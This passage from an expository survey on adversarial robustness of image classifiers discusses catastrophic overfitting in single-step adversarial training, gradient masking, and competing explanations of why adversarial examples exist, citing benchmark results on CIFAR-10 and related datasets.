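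ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by comparing the loss at three points on a straight line. If the loss is linear, its value at the middle point is the weighted average of its values at the ends, and ELLE penalises any difference. For 2a + b − 3ab, the rise is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1) but 0.75 halfway between them, so the penalty detects curvature that a single-step attack misses. Computing the penalty requires only forward passes.

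Pan lists AutoAttack results for these methods from a common benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The results are for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 |
| Single step, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 |
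| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 |

The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, so plain single-step training scores 37% rather than zero. Averaging the weights adds six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, more than the difference between many of the methods. GradAlign's lead over PGD without averaging is therefore weak evidence that single-step training with a penalty is better.

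ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10 means that at least one run did far worse than the others, probably because it collapsed. Penalizing a few sampled points evidently does not guarantee linearity throughout the budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ELLE was stable and scored 18.81%, ahead of GradAlign's 17.87%.

*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but was not necessary. The experiments used a simple network, so they are more useful as a counterexample to a general rule than as a guide to large models. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the linearity error with a smaller, scaled step, because it attributes the failure mainly to the sign method's fixed step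 length.

### A step size that follows the curvature

Unlike the penalties, which are meant to make the network suit a fixed step, SORA (Teymourian and colleagues) adjusts the step to the network. It uses second-order information (how the gradient itself changes), which it estimates from two gradients that single-step training already computes.

PertAlign is the cosine between the gradient g at the random starting point, which determines the attack, and the gradient g′ at the perturbed image. It measures alignment along the actual attack instead of at a random point. Training already runs backpropagation at the perturbed image to update the weights, and extending it by one layer gives g′, the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

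For a short step, the new gradient is approximately g plus the step length times Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and v is the direction of the step. Only the part of this change perpendicular to g turns the gradient. If that part is a small fraction t of the length of g, the cosine between g and the new gradient is about 1 − t²/2. A low PertAlign therefore indicates strong curvature along the step.

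In one training run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under single-step and many-step attacks visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at about the same time, but it requires extra gradient calculations.

SORA sets the step size with a related ratio. Let p be the sign of g. The slope of the loss along the step is p·g = ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end, so the ratio

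ν = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

is 1 if the slope has not changed, 0 if the step ends at a peak, and negative if it has gone past one. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the peak lies at a distance of α₀/(1 − ν), where α₀ is the length of the step that gave ν.

For the loss 2a + b − 3ab, the slope along the sign direction is 3 at the centre. After a step of 0.25 in each value it is 1.5, so ν is 0.5 and the formula puts the peak at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The loss on this line does peak there, with a value of 0.75. The single full step went to 1, where the loss is the same as at the centre.

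During training, SORA keeps a running average of ν over the batches and uses the formula to set the largest step for the next batch, subject to a cap. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and this largest step. The steps are long while the loss is nearly linear and shorten as it begins to bend. The random amounts also prevent the network from learning to resist one particular step length.

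Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented catastrophic overfitting and matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier single-step methods, with higher accuracy on unperturbed images. They used the same settings for all datasets and network designs. This matters in practice because needing many trial runs to find settings would cancel the time saved by single-step training. But the quadratic estimate still applies to only one line through the budget. In the example above, the largest rise on that line is 0.75, while the largest in the whole square is 4.

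### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental form of gradient masking in which adversarial examples still exist but a short gradient attack no longer finds them. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images. Testing with only the three-step attack would have suggested that training was going unusually well.

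Defences can also mask gradients through their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the result obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes. A defence may use an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. It may randomly transform the input or the network, so the gradient differs between runs. Or it may pass the input through so many repeated calculations that the gradient becomes extremely large or vanishes.

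Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that came with claims of white-box security but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers developed attacks for each of the three causes of obfuscated gradients and found that defences of this kind did not withstand them. Such a defence obstructs the calculation of the gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place, so an attacker can still find them by estimating a useful direction another way or by searching without gradients.

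Qin and colleagues argue that a linear loss rules out gradient masking, because the gradient then predicts the loss for every perturbation within the budget. This holds if the true linearity error is small. A small measured error is weaker evidence, because the search for the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation also uses gradients. Masking could hide a large gap from that search, just as it can hide adversarial examples from an attack.

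Comparing attacks of different strength is a more practical check. When Qin and colleagues strengthened their attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.18 points for their regularised network and by 5.64 points for an adversarially trained one. They suggest that even standard adversarial training may cause some masking. Accuracy fell much further for the network that Zhao and colleagues had protected from collapse at 16/255, from 33.99% under ten steps of PGD to 21.00% under 50 steps and 14.76% under AutoAttack.

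Researchers have often used a list of five typical symptoms to decide whether a defence masks its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that a defence can show none of these symptoms and still get most of its apparent robustness from gradients that mislead the attacker.

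## Whether linearity is the cause of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Measurements of near-linearity support the narrower claim that the gradient at an image is usually a good guide to a nearby adversarial example. They do not show that linearity causes these examples, and researchers still disagree about whether it does. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues survey explanations in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), listing local linearity alongside the geometry of decision boundaries, non-robust features and large input gradients, without choosing between them.

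### Finding adversarial examples and having them

Adversarial examples can exist even where an attacker has no gradient to follow. Szegedy et al. had suggested that they might lie in tiny pockets throughout the space of images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin turned this analogy into a classifier that correctly labels every irrational number as positive or negative but gives every rational number the wrong label. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no errors in a random test. Yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier has no gradient that would help an attacker find them.

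Conversely, a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin generated two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half was random noise in both classes, while the right half was black in one and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images per class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right.

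Suppose the 5,000 weights on the right are 1 and the score has to exceed 2,500 for the label "white". A white image has a margin of 2,500 and the L1 norm of the weights is 5,000, so the L-infinity distance to the boundary is 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. The attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, and a person could not tell the class of that image either. The classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it is robust because its gradient is small relative to its margin.

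For a network, the margin becomes the gap m between the logit of the true class and the logit of a rival. A perturbation of size ε that closes this gap lowers it by m over a distance of ε, so the dual norm of the gap's gradient must reach at least m/ε somewhere along the way. For example, if the gap is 5 and an L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 closes it, the L1 norm of the gradient must reach about 640. This is true of any network with differentiable or piecewise linear logits, however curved they are, so every explanation of adversarial examples in such networks has to account for a steep slope. If the network is nearly linear between the original image and the perturbed one, the slope is already steep at the original image, where the attacker first measures it.

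Linearity can also help the defender. Let G be the dual norm of the gap's gradient at the image, and let γ be the linearity error, measured on the gap instead of the loss. The true class keeps its lead over the rival whenever

m > εG + γ

A more linear network has a smaller γ, so it can be more robust if training also keeps G small relative to m. This is why penalizing the linearity error can improve robust accuracy. It also counts against the remedy Goodfellow and colleagues drew from their explanation, which was to develop training methods that could fit more nonlinear models.

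Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear account does not easily explain why iterative attacks work better than single-step ones. But this objection has little relevance to why adversarial examples exist, because they only require the slope to be steep, not constant.

### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If the loss is nearly linear, any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient raises it, and a long enough step in that direction causes an error. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected adversarial examples to fill broad regions, and their plot of the logits for an MNIST image suggested that they do.

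They also expected the regions of different models to overlap, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. They hypothesised that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data because learning generalises.

To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and showed the images that fooled it to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network. Softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network for 54.6% of these images, and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of this difference arises because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the images. Among the images that each shallow model misclassified, softmax regression matched the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%.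 These figures imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of the images and the RBF network about 29%.

The closer match with softmax regression fits the linearity hypothesis, because softmax regression is the linear model. The RBF network also chose the same wrong class as softmax regression 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that even it behaves partly linearly.

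It is hard to say how often two models with no similarity in weights would agree on the wrong digit. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement, but a model's errors can cluster in a few classes. When the group fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its false positives were 5s and none were 8s. A 4 also looks more like a 9 than a 0, so two quite different models might make the same mistake. The group acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every error that transfers.

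The RBF network, which responds strongly only near its stored points, was also their main example of a model that resists being confidently wrong. When the sign method fooled it, its average confidence was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits, so a user could have rejected the errors. On images of Gaussian noise, it never gave a class a probability above one half, while a maxout network did so for 98.35% of them.

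Part of this contrast comes from the output format. With ten classes, a softmax layer always gives the predicted class at least 10% probability, so it cannot make an error with 1.2% confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the maxout network's softmax layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, the false positive rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%.

The results do not show that nonlinearity would protect an accurate network. The RBF network was shallow and could not generalise well. The group also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but every network with enough of these units to resist the attack had a high training error. They attacked the RBF network with a single step. Single-step attacks are least reliable on strongly curved functions, so a many-step attack might have caused more errors. The transfer test used one simple dataset, and the group did not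 report how much the results varied between training runs.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin attribute the fragility of classifiers to the position of the boundary. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that leans along a direction in which images hardly vary can separate the classes correctly and still pass very close to the images. Ordinary test images do not vary enough in that direction to cross the boundary, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

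Suppose the first of two input values is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second value stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier with weights (1, 0) has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the data. With weights (1, 100), the second value changes the score by at most 0.1, so every prediction stays correct. But the gradient is 100 times as long, and the boundary is only about 0.01 away.

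Tanay and Griffin calculated how little such a tilt affects accuracy on Gaussian data. If the standard deviation in the tilting direction is a thousandth of that in the other direction, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical data point.

They produced the effect by replacing 5% of their half-black, half-white images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. They then trained linear support vector machines with and without regularisation, which here means accepting some training errors in exchange for smaller weights. They measured the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer.

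With regularisation, the tilt was about 3 degrees and changing a label still required an obvious change to the image. Without it, the classifier fitted all the noise images in the training set, the tilt reached 87 degrees, and barely perceptible perturbations that looked like static could change a label. Both classifiers were linear and had the same inputs and training images, so only the fitting method can explain the difference.

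On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in seven stages increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate stage. In the last three stages, the classifier overfitted, and its weights moved into directions of low variance. With strong regularisation, the weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and perturbations had to be plainly visible to fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin therefore doubt that the errors of logistic regression on MNIST explain the imperceptible perturbations that fool deep networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors had used those errors to support the linear account.

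Like the test on enlarged digits, these experiments count against the claim that linearity and many input dimensions are enough to make a classifier fragile. They are still consistent with the linear distance formula, because tilting increases the gradient relative to the margin and in that sense explains why the gradient is large.

Tanay and Griffin's argument is weakest when extended to deep networks. They tested only linear classifiers, and suggested by analogy that deep networks overfit through a nonlinear form of tilting. If so, networks trained on separate sets of images should tilt in different directions, which makes it hard to explain why their adversarial examples transfer. A direct test would remove a network's response to low-variance directions and measure both robustness and accuracy. If the network was overfitting, robustness should rise without a loss of test accuracy. If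 accuracy fell instead, those directions must have carried useful information.

### Predictive features that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks get useful information from patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if this number correlates with the true label, and robust if some correlation remains after the worst perturbation within the budget. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so a network will also learn useful features that are not robust.

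The theoretical model has two classes with Gaussian distributions around opposite means. If the input values vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A value that hardly varies therefore gets a large weight even if its mean differs only slightly between the classes.

Suppose the first value has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0.01 or −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 100. A classifier that uses both values classifies 92% of the data correctly, compared with 84% for one that uses only the first, but the distance from a class mean to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.02. The boundary has tilted along a direction of low variance, and no regulariser could remove the tilt without reducing accuracy.

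Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in photographs by relabelling a training set. They chose a target class for each image and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then replaced the original label with the target class, so the images looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

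In one version they chose the target classes at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that mapped each original class to one target class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
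|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is lower than for random targets but more convincing. Under the rule that Crawford and colleagues used, every picture of a dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned what each class looks like would call the dogs in the test set frogs and get every test image wrong. To score well above chance, a network has to learn patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of the target class. With random targets, some visible evidence for the target class may leak into the perturbed images, though the researchers expect this effect to be small.

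These features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on the normal test set after this training were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when they were trained normally. Goodfellow and colleagues had also attributed transfer to models learning similar functions, but they did not show that the shared directions carry information about the classes.

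In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features by altering unrelated images until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the original training images. A network trained normally on the altered images was somewhat robust. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network had 42.2% accuracy under PGD at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They attribute this gap to non-robust features that the network relearned from the altered images.

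The result at 3/255 is a problem for a strong version of the linear account, in which networks are fragile because people build them from nearly linear units. The networks had the same design and ordinary training, but different training images made one much more robust. Non-robust features are still compatible with near-linear logits. They give a reason for the steep slope, because a network must respond strongly to a faint pattern to use it.

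Non-robust features are unlikely to be the only cause of adversarial examples, because ordinary networks also become easier to fool when researchers enlarge images by duplicating pixels, which adds no new information about the class. Training networks on images with and without non-robust features, at several sizes, would help separate the effect of these features from that of image size. If non-robust features were the whole cause, networks trained on images without them should not become more fragile as the images grow.

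### Adversarial examples specific to one network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples might have other causes. They cited Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues reproduced this with an attack that pushes one network towards the target class while keeping a group of similarly trained networks on the original class. Training on relabelled images from this attack gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, both close to guessing.

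These examples were also fragile. After small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, the attacked network again gave 85.7% of them their original label, whereas 95.1% of the adversarial examples from ordinary PGD kept the target label.

To estimate how common such cases are in ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting points. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. They call an adversarial example a "bug" if it leaves that output largely unchanged. The table counts successful attacks with a fraction below 0.10. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that favours weights where small changes hardly raise the loss.

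| Budget | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary training | Share of bugs, ordinary training | Accuracy under PGD, SAM | Share of bugs, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, almost all the adversarial examples for the ordinary network also affected the other four, which supports the feature account. At 1/255, most did not. This result may overstate the share of examples that don't depend on shared features, because a tiny perturbation along a shared feature could move an input just over one network's boundary while the other networks stay confident in the original class.

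SAM reduced the share of bugs without making the shared features more robust. The average perturbation needed to manipulate those features was 0.013 in L-infinity with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss for the target class has a sharper minimum around a bug than around other adversarial examples. They conclude that bugs come from sharpness in the loss rather than from features of the data.

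If this is right, neither the linear account nor the feature account explains bugs well. But bugs might instead come from the initial random weights, which training can leave unchanged in directions where the images do not vary. These weights differ from network to network, so an attack along such a direction would fail to transfer even if the network were nearly linear there. Training several networks from the same initial weights on different images would test this, because the bugs should then transfer more often.

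### Classes that fill almost all of the input space

Salvatore and colleagues' March 2026 account starts from the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. In most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, this set contains every input to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes the threshold.

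They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and equals the number of directions if the variance is the same in each. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10.

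Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in so many directions must come very close to every image. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term for any distance by which the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's radius. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The model therefore explains why the distance shrinks as the ellipsoid's dimension grows, but not why real adversarial perturbations are so short.

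They also tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, averaging as few as about 250 dimensions, and their sets lay farther from random noise. Samples from most sets looked like noise, but in one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from classes with 80 to 140 dimensions looked like recognisable deer, dogs and horses. The relationship is loose. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions per class, so a network can evidently be considerably robust even when its sets have nearly all the dimensions.

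The sampling method may account for part of the result. Uniform noise already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a short path from each noise image reaches 90% probability, the samples stay close to their starting points and still vary in almost every direction, whatever the shape of the set. A count near 3,072 then mainly shows that the path was short, as it would be if the gradient were steep. Consistent with this, the number of dimensions for CLIP was about the same for a meaningless string of letters as for descriptions of real scenes, over 135,000 out of 150,528.

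A full-dimensional set also does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Each class of a linear classifier is full-dimensional, because it occupies one side of a flat boundary. In the half-black, half-white example, the set of inputs labelled "white" has all 10,000 dimensions, yet a black image is half the brightness range away from it. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise and from natural images were strongly correlated across their networks, but this need not hold for every classifier.

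Their account is therefore compatible with near-linear logits. It describes across the whole input space what a steep gradient describes around one image. They regard the dimension as the fundamental cause and argue that networks cannot become fully robust without reducing it. However, none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce it, so the correlation does not show which property causes the other. A better test would reduce the dimension during training while keeping the gradient the same size relative to the logit gap. If robust accuracy still rose, the dimension would affect robustness independently of the relative gradient size. Starting the sampling from photographs as well as from noise would show how much the count depends on the starting points.
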